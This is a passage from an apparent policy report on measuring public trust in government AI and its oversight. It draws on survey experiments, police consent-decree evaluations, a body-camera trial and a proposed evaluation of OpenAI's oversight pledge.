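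People view some aspects of government differently from others. Federal News Network's *The public's opinion of civil servants continues to climb* (2026) covers a yearly poll by the Partnership for Public Service. The share of people who agree that civil servants are committed workers has risen by 15 points since 2021, and among Republicans it rose from 52% to 63% in the past year. But AP-NORC found that the share of people with high trust in the government's information about health care fell from 26% to 16% between 2024 and 2026. Depending on which poll they chose, someone could report that Americans' opinion of their government was improving or getting worse.

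As a precaution, researchers can add a question about something the reform could not have affected. If an agency's AI gets a new auditor and confidence in the AI rises, but confidence in the post office rises just as much, the auditor is probably not the reason.

### Comparing countries

More than 40% of people in Norway, Britain, Ireland, Estonia and several other countries had low confidence in their government's use of AI. Korea and Switzerland had notably larger shares of people with positive expectations. Norway's place on the list is surprising because trust in government there is high. The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI than others in the same country, but that people in countries with higher trust are not necessarily more optimistic.

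These differences between countries may be real, and the OECD suggests that experience with digital services and cultural attitudes to technology contribute to them. But people in different countries may also use the scale differently. A 6 might be faint praise in one country and a good mark in another, and because the OECD's cutoff falls between 5 and 6, a small difference in how people use the scale could move many of them across it. Translation adds to the problem because words for "confident" vary in strength.

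Researchers can reduce the problem by having people in every country rate the same fictional agency, then using those ratings to adjust their other answers. Comparing each country with its own earlier results is simpler and works as long as people there keep using the scale the same way.

### How many people to ask

Suppose a government wants to know whether a reform has raised confidence in human oversight from the OECD's 37% to 40%. It surveys one random sample before the reform and another afterwards. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of people needed in each wave is about

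*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares before and after, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.37 and 0.40, this gives 7.84 × 0.473 / 0.0009, or about 4,100 people per wave. Many polls have only about 1,000. Two waves of that size can reliably detect only changes of about six points.

Real surveys are less precise than the formula implies because it assumes a simple random sample, while pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample match the population. AP-NORC interviewed 1,036 people and reported a margin of error of 4.1 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.0. A survey with the same loss of precision would need about 7,500 people per wave to detect the three-point rise. With waves of 1,000, it would detect only changes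 of about eight points or more.

An oversight reform may well have a smaller effect than that, because most people won't hear about it. If one person in ten hears about a reform, and confidence in that group rises by 20 points, confidence in the whole population rises by only two points. Detecting a rise from 37% to 39% takes about 9,200 people per wave, even with simple random samples. A government could instead compare people who have heard of the reform with people who haven't, but those who have may already have been more interested in politics or more trusting.

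Interviewing the same people in both waves requires a smaller sample, because most of the differences between individuals cancel out. If the correlation between a person's first and second answers is 0.6, about 1,650 people are enough to detect the rise from 37% to 40%. But an interview about government AI may lead people to pay more attention to the subject, and by the second wave they may no longer be typical of the public.

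## Experiments on how people respond to safeguards on government AI

People who have heard of an oversight reform may already differ from people who haven't, so survey experiments randomly assign who reads about a safeguard. Some respondents read a text that describes the safeguard, and others read the same text with that description removed. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the description.

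That difference is the effect of being told about a safeguard, not of the safeguard itself. Suppose people read that an outside auditor will check a welfare agency's software, and their trust in the agency rises by five points. It would have risen just as much if the auditor did not exist, because respondents had only the text to go on. A real auditor might also change how officials behave, and most citizens would never hear of it. Survey experiments capture neither of these things, but they can show which facts about oversight people notice and what they conclude from them.

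### Adding a safeguard to the description

The Belgian study *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* comes closest to testing oversight reforms directly. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest described three federal AI projects to respondents: spotting potholes, predicting tax fraud, and tracking crowds at events through their mobile phones. All respondents also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and that it is not always clear why an AI program reaches a decision.

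Most respondents then read about one or more safeguards. The first experiment had 12 groups, and its safeguards included independent lawyers hired to supervise the projects, a law setting out what agencies could use AI for, and a rule that every decision must be explainable. The second had eight groups. Its safeguards were a thorough human check of the AI's results, extra checks against discrimination, and a tamper-proof log of every attempt to access the data.

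Reading about the safeguards made little difference to people's trust in the projects, their support for the policy or their willingness to provide data. *Considering fairness in a broader sense*, an earlier presentation of preliminary results, reports no significant difference between the control group and any other group in the first experiment. In the second, the information on discrimination checks and the access log may have helped slightly, but the result was not robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. For example, people who worried about privacy trusted the projects less, whichever safeguards they had read about.

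This result has several possible explanations other than public indifference to oversight. The experiment split its respondents into 12 groups, so it could have missed a small effect. The text about the lawyers began with the government acknowledging legal concerns, which may have offset any reassurance the safeguard gave. Some respondents may also have had good reasons to discount the safeguards, since the government had hired the lawyers itself and an access log protects people only if someone independent reads it.

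A right of appeal did little better in Britain. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 1,462 people to rate whether they would prefer public servants (0) or an AI program (100) to decide claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The program was up to three weeks faster but wrongly rejected up to 20% more claims. Some participants also read that claimants could seek redress for rejections they thought were unfair.

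People told about the right to appeal were more likely than the others to believe that an appeal was possible, so they had taken the information in. But it barely changed their preference, with a standardised effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, says the appeal right "slightly increased trust". The published estimate is for preference, not trust, and it does not establish even a slight increase.

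In the study, benefit claimants were also 5.7 points less willing than other people to let AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A safeguard that satisfies the public on average may therefore not satisfy the people whose cases the system decides.

### Choosing between two systems

People seem to care much more about appeals when they have to choose between a system that allows appeals and one that does not. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary AI-assisted permit systems with randomly varied features and picked one system from each pair. All of them considered work visas first. Half then considered parking permits that officials had little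 discretion over, and the other half considered ones with wide discretion.

The table shows how much each change altered the chance that people picked a system, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
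| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No sharing of personal data with other departments | not tested | +7 | +8 |
| A private company developed the algorithm, not the government | −5 | not tested | not tested |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Losing the right of appeal mattered about as much as a moderate loss of accuracy. Human involvement mattered least, although governments often present it as the main safeguard. Its effect was clearly distinguishable from zero only for visas. There was little sign that a larger human role made people more tolerant of an inaccurate or expensive system.

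Appeals mattered in the permit study but not in the Universal Credit study. One likely reason is that Horvath and colleagues showed people two permit systems side by side, which made a missing appeal hard to overlook, while Dong and colleagues showed each person only one version. Some of the permit systems also explicitly ruled out appeals, whereas Dong and colleagues' comparison group read nothing about them and may have assumed that the usual ones existed.

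Real announcements are more like the Universal Credit study, because a government that introduces an appeal right rarely shows the public a rival system without one. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that real citizens may never see such complete information. Their respondents were also told each algorithm's accuracy as a fact. In practice, someone has to measure that accuracy, and the public has to decide whether to believe the measurement.

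### Who runs the system, and whether they are able to

In the United States, people responded to which agency was using AI but not to whether it was equipped to do so. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 people between November 2021 and January 2022 for *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*. Respondents read about a law enforcement agency considering an AI tool. The researchers randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, whether the tool predicted crime or looked for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

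Respondents trusted the sheriff to use the tool responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes and share their data for the sheriff's tool. This preference depended heavily on party. Republicans trusted the sheriff about 0.6 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff very slightly less. The answers may reflect respondents' views of the FBI more than their views of the AI.

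The admission that the agency lacked expertise had no detectable effect. Among people who read about the FBI, the estimated effect was a 0.02-point drop in trust, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 0.14 to a rise of about 0.09. At least in that group, the experiment rules out a drop as large as the 0.27-point gap between the sheriff and the FBI, but not one about half that size. Schiff and colleagues find the lack of response worrying, because a public that does not react to an agency's limitations cannot hold it to account for them.

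However, the wording may have softened the admission. The agency said it hoped to have the expertise in future, which could sound responsible. Respondents who disliked predictive policing might even have been relieved that the police could not make full use of it. No group read that the agency was well equipped, so the experiment compared people who read that the agency lacked expertise with people who read nothing about its expertise.

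On average, people also did not prefer AI that checks police officers to AI that predicts crime. The researchers had expected them to, given public concern about police misconduct. Republicans leaned more towards predictive policing than Democrats did, and the two parties' preferences roughly cancelled out.

### Access and explanation

Openness about an algorithm can mean letting outsiders examine it or explaining its decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared the two in scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust more than access did, although the effects varied between the scenarios. The effects also extended in part to trust in the official who made the decision.

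Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. Explanations again raised trust, but unlike in the original study, access also mattered. Effects were larger when officials had more discretion.

The preference for explanations makes sense because a refused applicant can use a reason but probably can't use source code. But access to the algorithm may protect better against misuse. The agency writes its own explanations, and it can give a plausible one for an improper decision. Outside experts who can examine the algorithm may find problems the agency would not mention, and the public can learn about them from the experts. People who respond only to explanations are giving more weight to the agency's account of itself than to outside scrutiny.

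Even a basic explanation may raise trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. In the first, with 717 people, the explanations covered the procedure, the rationale for a recommendation, or both. All three kinds increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

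*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel that they understand an algorithm. This false sense of understanding can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. The study was about consumers, not government, but public bodies make similar offers when they publish a link to technical documents that few people open.

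Wang and Guan's 2023 meta-analysis found that transparency has a positive but small average effect on trust in government. Most of the research it covers is not about AI.

### Describing the benefits and the risks

A British experiment gives an idea of how much favourable publicity alone can raise trust. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,201 people each read three short texts about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it and emphasised the benefits. The rest added to this second version a paragraph on one of three risks: that government would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could properly see how it reached them.

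Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. Part of this rise may come from the questions used, since one of the two was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and respondents had just read how AI would improve its work. The text also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points. People can apparently think better of a government's performance while feeling less able to influence it.

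When the text mentioned any of the three risks, trust fell below the level among people who read about human officials. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. In the group that read about dependence on AI, 82% felt a lack of control, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

These effects are much larger than those of the added safeguards in Belgium or the appeal right for Universal Credit. In the permit experiment, too, ruling out an appeal made a system clearly less popular. People seem to react more strongly to reading that a protection is missing than to reading that one exists. The studies used different questions and samples, so this comparison is only suggestive. Wuttke and colleagues had no group that read about a risk and then about a safeguard against it, so their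 results do not show whether oversight would have restored the lost trust.

If the pattern is real, it gives departments a bad incentive, because they would gain trust by describing only the benefits of their AI and lose it by honestly describing the limits of their oversight.

### Do people respond more to strong safeguards than to empty ones?

A safeguard is empty if it would rarely detect or prevent misuse, however reassuring it sounds. If people respond equally to empty and strong safeguards, a rise in trust after a government announces a safeguard is poor evidence that oversight has improved.

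The permit experiment accidentally tests this. For the systems with the least human involvement, respondents read that an administrator "processes the application" while the algorithm makes 100% of the decision. An official who handles the paperwork but decides nothing is close to an empty safeguard. Replacing that official with one who makes 75% of the decision raised the chance that respondents chose the system by only one to four percentage points.

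Respondents might have noticed that the role was empty and still not wanted more human involvement, so the small difference does not prove that they missed it. More human discretion does not always protect people better, because officials can be biased or play favourites. For parking permits that depended on personal need, the most popular arrangement gave the official only 25% of the decision.

Evidence on audits is also incomplete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that argues for independent audits of AI companies, cites research from several industries in which auditing made organisations' claims seem more credible than self-reporting did. It also cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to testing by the government. Describing a claim as audited therefore appears to make it more credible, but a careless audit might add as much credibility as a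 thorough one, and comparing audited claims with unaudited ones can't rule that out.

### An experiment that would test discernment

A better test would vary both the strength of the overseer and what it found. Each respondent would read about an agency's AI programme and an overseer that had reviewed it. Some would read that the overseer picks files at random, sees all the agency's records and caught eight out of ten cases of misuse that testers had planted. Others would read that it sees only files the agency chooses and caught two out of ten. Both overseers would wrongly report misuse in 2% of properly run programmes. Half of each group would then read that the overseer found no serious misuse, and the other half that it found some. Everyone would then rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the agency used the programme properly.

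The table shows the expected answers from three kinds of respondent, all of whom start out 70% confident. The first row uses the detection rates from the earlier worked example. The second assumes that people treat either overseer as finding half of all misuse. The third assumes that people are ten points more confident whenever the overseer is strong, with the ten points chosen only for illustration.

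| Kind of respondent | Weak overseer, clean report | Strong overseer, clean report | Weak overseer, adverse report | Strong overseer, adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 74 | 92 | 19 | 6 |
| Ignores the overseer's strength | 82 | 82 | 9 | 9 |
| Finds strong oversight reassuring whatever it reports | 74 | 84 | 19 | 29 |

For discerning people, a stronger overseer adds 18 points after good news and subtracts 13 after bad news. The difference between those effects, 31 points, measures discernment. It is zero for the other two kinds of respondent.

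An experiment must include adverse reports to distinguish discerning people from people who simply like the sound of strong oversight. After a clean report, both groups become more confident when the overseer is strong.

The prediction for adverse reports also depends on their wording. The table assumes that the overseer reports only whether it found serious misuse. If it reported the number of breaches instead, the prediction would reverse, and a weak overseer's report would worry discerning people more than a strong one's. Ten breaches found by an overseer that catches 80% of them suggest a total of about 12 or 13, while ten found by an overseer that catches 20% suggest about 50. Researchers would have to settle the wording and the matching prediction before collecting data, or they could mistake good reasoning for bad.

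People might also draw conclusions about an agency from its overseer. They may suspect that an agency with a weak overseer has something to hide, or think that one with a strong overseer behaves better because it expects to be caught. To prevent both inferences, the text could explain that a lottery assigned the overseers and that the review covered a period before anyone knew which overseer the agency would get. Two more groups could read about the overseer but not its findings, which would show whether the overseer's strength alone changed people's confidence.

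Experiments could also vary how impressive the overseer sounds separately from what it can do. One version might describe a "National AI Integrity Council" that meets twice a year and sees no records, and another an obscure audit unit with full access to records. If a clean report from the council raised confidence more than one from the audit unit, people would be responding to appearances. Respondents should also rate the government in general, because someone who reads that a strong overseer exposed misuse may trust the programme less but think better of the system that caught it.

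Such an experiment need not be unusually large. In the Universal Credit study, answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that much variation, the experiment would need roughly 1,000 people across the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points, about a third of the ideal. Detecting a gap of five points would take about 4,100 people, close to the number that Schiff and colleagues surveyed.

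None of the experiments described here varies an overseer's strength and its findings in combination. Schiff and colleagues list oversight and accountability structures among the subjects for future research. Leidorf-Tidå and König, in *Designing for trust*, use a choice experiment to study which regulatory regimes citizens support for trustworthy AI. That is closer to the question, but people could support strict regulation and still be unable to tell whether a regulator that reported no problems had looked properly.

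## Telling whether a reform caused a change in trust

A reform's effect on trust is the difference between trust after the reform and what trust would have been at the same time without it. Evaluators cannot observe the latter, so they have to estimate it from earlier surveys, other agencies or people who heard nothing about the reform.

Suppose that 49% of people trust an institution before a reform and 41% trust it a year later. If trust would have dropped to 38% without the reform, the reform raised it by three points, even though trust fell by eight points between the two surveys.

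### Background trends

The 49% and 41% are the real shares of Americans who had a great deal of confidence in the military in 2025 and 2026. Seck (2026) reports in *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* that the share was 70% in 2018. Most oversight reforms would change trust by far less than the 29 points lost between 2018 and 2026.

The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), the source of the latest figure, also found fewer people confident that the military could win a war overseas or stay out of party politics. Its interviews took place just after midterm elections in which the war in Iran was a prominent issue. A new auditor for military AI would have had to compete with the war and the elections for the public's attention.

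The decline was also uneven, which makes it hard to correct for. The yearly figures from the Reagan Institute (2025) fell by 25 points between November 2018 and November 2021, or about eight points a year, and then stayed between 45% and 51% until 2025. An evaluator who extended the trend in late 2021 would have predicted about 37% for November 2022. The actual figure was 48%, so a reform introduced during that year that had no effect would have seemed to raise confidence by 11 points.

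A comparison with another institution can remove part of the trend. Between 2018 and 2025, confidence in the police fell by 18 points and confidence in the military by 21, so most of the military's decline may have had causes that affected both. But from one survey to the next, the changes in confidence in the two institutions differed by about three points on average, and once by six, partly because of sampling error. An evaluator who used the police as the only comparison could not distinguish a three-point effect of a military reform from the usual difference between these changes.

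### Measuring before and after

In the simplest design, researchers ask the same questions several times before and after a reform. They use the earlier answers to project what people would have said without the reform, then subtract that projection from the later answers. This works only if the earlier pattern would have continued and nothing else changed trust at about the same time. It also requires more than one survey before the reform, because a single survey can't show a pattern.

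Most of the evidence on real reforms comes from policing, not AI. Northern Ireland's Police Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the police, has commissioned surveys of public opinion about the office since 2000, an unusually long record for an overseer. The Ombudsman's *Public Awareness of the Police Complaints System in Northern Ireland* (2026) found that 91% of adults had heard of the office in 2025. Of those, 88% thought it was independent of the police, but only 62% were confident that it handled complaints impartially, the lowest share since 2018. The share who expected fair treatment if they complained fell from 86% in 2019 to 72% in 2025.

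Belief in the office's independence stayed between 88% and 92% in recent years. People can evidently lose confidence in an overseer they still think is independent, so a reform that makes an overseer more independent may not be enough to keep the public's confidence.

These surveys cannot show whether having an ombudsman raised trust in the police, because their questions are about the ombudsman and there is no similar region without one for comparison. The fall in expected fairness is also uncertain, because the survey moved mainly online in 2020 and people may answer a web form differently from an interviewer. The percentages also leave out everyone who answered "don't know". More than 1,000 people had heard of the office, but only 708 gave a yes or no on fair treatment.

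In Chicago, the measured change in opinion of the police depends on the starting date. Since March 2019 the city's police have been under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to change how they use force, train officers and deal with misconduct. The court's monitors asked residents the same questions in surveys labelled 2020, 2022 and 2024. The Independent Monitoring Team's *Community Survey Report* (2025) gives the share of adults who thought the police were doing a good job in their neighbourhood as 52% in the first survey and 47% in the third.

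Ratings dropped in 2022 and then partly recovered. The survey report describes the 2024 ratings as comparable to those in 2020. In another document, the Independent Monitoring Team wrote that community trust "had risen" in its 2024 survey, which is true of the overall ratings compared with 2022. The first survey ended in February 2020, just before the pandemic and the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, so the 2022 drop may have had little to do with the decree.

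The decree had already been in force for eight months when interviews for the 2020 survey began, so even that survey was not a true baseline. Starting from an earlier survey makes the reform look more successful. The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* cites a 2016 survey in which 20% of Chicagoans thought the police treated all citizens fairly. In the monitors' first survey, slightly less than half said the police treated people fairly. The comparison is rough because the surveys differed. The 2016 survey also followed the release of a video of an officer killing 17-year-old Laquan McDonald, and months of protests. Governments often introduce reforms after a scandal, when trust is unusually low, and trust may then recover whether or not the reforms work.

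Changes among the people most exposed to a reform are sometimes more informative than the average change. Chicago's police stop Black men aged 18 to 25 more than any other group, so the monitors surveyed an extra sample of them. The share who thought the police were doing a good job across the city rose from 20% to 27%. The share who approved of the police in their own neighbourhood rose from 26% to 30%, a change too small to distinguish from chance with samples of 346 and 424. Among young Black men who had dealt with the police in the past year, ratings of how well officers explained the reason for a stop improved by 17 points.

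White and Latino residents became more critical over the same period. One would expect this pattern if the decree had improved how officers treat the people they stop, while most other residents noticed only the background trend. The pattern is not conclusive, because the background trend may have differed between groups. About half of the men aged 18 to 25 in 2024 were also too young for the first survey, so the comparison is partly between different people.

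An evaluator also has to know how much of a reform has been carried out. By June 2026, after more than seven years, Chicago's police had fully complied with 32% of the decree's requirements, up from 25% in the previous report, according to WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026). Full compliance means the department has shown over time that it follows the new rules. For another 41% of the requirements, it had trained most officers but not yet shown that it consistently followed the rules, and for about 25% it had only written a policy. The 2024 survey measured trust even earlier in the process, and fewer than 15% of residents felt well informed about the reforms. The lack of a clear rise in trust by then is therefore weak evidence about what a completed reform would do.

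The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argues that the decree had little effect on conduct either. Police killings began to fall sharply around 2015, well before the decree. Officers filed an average of 381 use-of-force reports a month before the decree and 337 after, but the decline in reports was gradual and may have had other causes. The timing is a good reason to doubt that the decree caused the fall in killings, but oversight more generally may still have contributed. The federal investigation that led to the decree began in December 2015, and officers may have become more careful once they expected scrutiny.

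Complaints against the police rose from 80 or 90 a week shortly before the decree to just over 100 after it. A rise in complaints can mean that police conduct got worse or that more people thought complaining was worthwhile. The monitors' survey is evidence against the second explanation, since residents said in 2024 that they were less likely to complain than in 2020.

Los Angeles had better results, but they are no easier to interpret. *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (Stone, Foglesong and Cole, 2009) found that satisfaction with the police had risen, that 83% of residents thought the police were doing a good or excellent job, and that serious uses of force had fallen every year since 2004. But William Bratton had become chief in 2002 with a programme of his own, and crime had fallen in every police division. Stone and colleagues treat the decree and Bratton's leadership as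 two parts of a single experiment. Without a comparison city, nobody can tell how much of the improvement the decree caused.

### Introducing a reform in stages

If a reform reaches agencies at different times, those still waiting can show what would have happened without it. In the invented example in the table, ten agencies get a new auditor in early 2027, ten more in early 2028 and the last ten in 2029, and a survey measures average trust in each group at the end of every year.

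| Agencies that get an auditor in | Trust in 2026 | Trust in 2027 | Trust in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| 2028 | 46% | 40% | 41% |
| 2029 | 48% | 42% | 39% |

Trust in the 2027 group fell by two points in the year it got its auditors. Trust in the other groups fell by six, so the estimated effect is a gain of four points. In 2028, trust in the second group rose by one point while trust in the agencies still waiting for auditors fell by three, which again gives an estimated gain of four. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the auditors lowered trust in the first year and barely raised it in the second.

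The calculation assumes that trust in all the groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform. Surveys from several earlier years can partly test this. The calculation also assumes that agencies don't change their conduct in advance, and that news about one agency doesn't affect trust in another. Evaluators should compare each new group with agencies that have no auditor yet. Agencies that already have one make a poor comparison because its effect may still be growing.

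The order in which agencies receive a reform should not depend on need. If a government sends auditors to the most troubled agencies first, their recovery from a scandal will look like an effect of the auditors. Choosing the order at random avoids this. The evaluator also needs enough agencies. Asking 10,000 people about two agencies would measure trust in each precisely, but an unrelated scandal at one could still determine the result.

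American courts have put police departments under supervision at different times, so researchers can make a similar comparison, although the order was not random. The number of cases is small. The Manhattan Institute cites a count of 79 federal interventions since 1995, 20 of which led to consent decrees. Research published by LSE (2020) found that federal intervention reduced police killings only where a court had appointed a monitor. This supports the idea that someone has to check whether an agency keeps its promises, but the study measured conduct, not trust. It also relied on an independent database of deaths, because official sources probably miss about half of them. Evaluations of government AI could have the same problem if agencies are the only source of figures on their own misuse.

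### Assigning a reform at random

When chance decides who gets a reform, researchers don't need to assume parallel trends. The police in Washington DC used random assignment when they introduced body-worn cameras, which many people hoped would improve officers' behaviour and the public's view of the police. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, describes the trial, which involved 2,224 officers.

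The researchers grouped officers by district and background, then randomly assigned 1,189 of them to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They published their analysis plan before they had the results. They used police and court records to compare the two groups over at least seven months. They also checked that officers had kept to their assignments. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 for those without.

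The cameras had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes. The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program* gives a best estimate of 74 more reported uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, but the data were compatible with anything from 97 fewer to 244 more. Complaints were slightly more common among officers with cameras, but the difference could be due to chance. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, though the trial can't rule out a small one.

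The cameras may have affected both groups, which could explain the result. Officers with and without cameras responded together to about a third of calls, and an officer without one might behave better beside a colleague who is recording. Yokum and colleagues checked for this by comparing each group's record before and after the cameras arrived. Neither group had changed, which makes this explanation less likely.

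The trial did not measure trust. The Lab @ DC, a research team in the city government, listed the effect on the perceived legitimacy of the police among the questions it still had to answer. Assigning cameras to individual officers was a poor way to study public trust, since residents meet officers from both groups and hear about the programme as a whole. A trial of trust would have had to assign cameras to whole police districts, and Washington has only seven to compare.

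Body cameras are unusually well studied. The review *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* counted at least 30 evaluations in six or seven years. Licence-plate readers, the technology behind Flock's network, also spread rapidly, but only a few studies had tested whether they prevented crime.

### Assigning news at random

Some reforms, such as public algorithm registers, apply to everyone at once, so a government cannot assign them at random. Amsterdam and Helsinki publish online lists of algorithms they use, and British public bodies publish similar records. A city can still send a randomly chosen half of its residents a link to a register entry about a service they use. Some weeks later, researchers can ask both halves the same questions about trust.

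Suppose a quarter of the people who got the link read the entry, and nobody else did. If average trust is one point higher among everyone who got the link than among those who didn't, the effect on those who read the entry is 1 ÷ 0.25, or four points. This assumes that the link changed trust only by getting people to read the entry. A friendly letter from the city might raise trust even among people who don't read the entry, so the other half should get an equally friendly letter about something else.

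A trial of this kind measures only the effect of learning about a register. To find out whether a register also improves officials' conduct, a city could add departments to it in random order and compare how their officials behave. Counting visits to the register's website would show only that people had opened it.

Randomly assigning both a reform and the publicity about it separates their effects. A government could draw lots to decide which local offices get an auditor first, then write to a random half of the residents those offices serve to tell them about the auditor. Any difference in trust between residents of the audited offices who got no letter and residents of offices still waiting would come from better service, local news or other experience of the reform. Any further difference among residents who got the letter would come from the publicity. The government should not send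 the letter to residents of the waiting offices, because it would falsely tell them that their office has an auditor.

### When trust becomes a target

Officials whose budgets or careers depend on a trust score have a reason to raise it in the cheapest way. A measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from changing it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Favourable texts about AI, like those that raised trust in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, cost far less than an audit office.

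Officials can also raise the score by delaying a bad report until after the survey, or by choosing the most favourable question or starting date. They may not intend to mislead anyone. If a survey has 20 questions, the reform has no effect and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one result passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Answers about trust tend to move together, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. An evaluator can avoid picking a favourable result by naming one main outcome in advance.

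OpenAI wrote that it would judge the progress of its oversight initiative itself. The company sells AI to governments, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the public has more reason to trust government AI. But an evaluation by a sponsor can still be credible. In the Washington trial, a city government studied its own programme, and one of the three researchers worked in the police chief's office, but the researchers reported that the cameras had no detectable effect. They had published their plan in advance, so they could not quietly switch to a more flattering outcome, and two statistical teams ran the analysis separately.

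Northern Ireland's Police Ombudsman publishes even its worst survey results. Two universities run the survey, and the office reports the answers to the same five questions every year under a code for official statistics. Because it has committed to publishing these figures, it can't easily drop one that falls.

### How to evaluate a pledge like OpenAI's

OpenAI plans to carry out its initiative over the year from August 2026. Its $5 million offer is unlikely to be enough for every overseer in every democracy, so some will probably have to wait or go without. Choosing by lottery would be fair and would create a comparison group. If 24 oversight offices applied, for example, a lottery could give 12 of them the tools in the first year and the other 12 a year later.

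Neither OpenAI nor the agencies under review should choose the evaluator or control the evaluator's pay. A research council or national audit office could make the appointment. Under OpenAI's plan, the participating institutions keep control of the evidence and findings, so OpenAI may not have the data to judge whether reviewers are doing better. The evaluator would therefore need security clearance and an agreement with each institution that includes the right to publish the overall results, even if they are disappointing.

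Before the lottery, the evaluator would publish the outcomes it plans to measure and the result that would count as failure for each. The thresholds in the table are only illustrations.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Plant the same kinds of misuse in the records of all 24 offices and count how many cases reviewers find | Offices with the tools find less than 10 percentage points more than the others |
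| Misuse | Have a separate team check a random sample of real uses at every agency under review | Misuse falls no faster at agencies whose overseers have the tools |
| Public evidence | Compare published reports with the separate team's findings | A clean report from an office with the tools has a likelihood ratio below 2 |
| Trust | Show randomly chosen people a real report and ask how far they trust the agency | Reports from offices with the tools separate good agencies from bad ones no better than other reports do |

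The separate team must use the same methods everywhere and must not use the new tools. Otherwise, agencies with better-equipped overseers would appear to have more misuse because the tools found more of it. Measuring the detection rate with planted cases takes a fairly small sample. If the cases were independent, about 80 in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, whereas detecting a small change in public trust takes thousands of interviews.

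With a false alarm rate of 2%, a clean report meets the threshold for public evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2, only if the overseer finds about half of all serious misuse and publishes what it finds. If the tools raise the detection rate from 20% to 40%, reviewers will do their duty much better, but the ratio will be only about 1.6, so OpenAI's initiative would pass its first test and fail the second.

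The evaluator should look at the gap in trust between well-run and badly run agencies, not at average trust. Suppose that people who read reports from offices without the tools give well-run agencies an average of 75 out of 100 and badly run ones 70, while people who read reports from offices with the tools give them 80 and 50. If there are equally many agencies of each kind, average trust is 7.5 points lower with the tools. This would still be a success, because the gap has grown from 5 points to 30. All the respondents answer in the same weeks, so a war or an election is unlikely to explain the difference.

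With only 24 offices, the evaluation could miss a modest effect on misuse. The results would also apply mainly to offices willing to enter the lottery, which may be more competent or more confident than the rest. Showing people reports is artificial, since few would otherwise read them. The evaluator could also survey people who have seen no report, but their answers would probably change little unless the findings make the news.

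## Measuring trust in secret programmes

The evaluation outlined for OpenAI's pledge would show people a real report and ask how much they trust the agency. A secret programme may have no public report, and respondents may not know it exists. How much a survey can still measure depends on the kind of secret.

### Shallow and deep secrets

The legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that officials are hiding something, even if they don't know the details, and deep if outsiders don't suspect that there is anything to know. The Pentagon's use of Google's Gemini models is partly a shallow secret, because the press has reported the contract but the public doesn't know what most officers and analysts do with the models. Outsiders can't name a current deep secret, but some of the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked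 in 2013 had been deep secrets to most Americans. A programme can be a deep secret to the public and a shallow one to a legislator who has heard its name.

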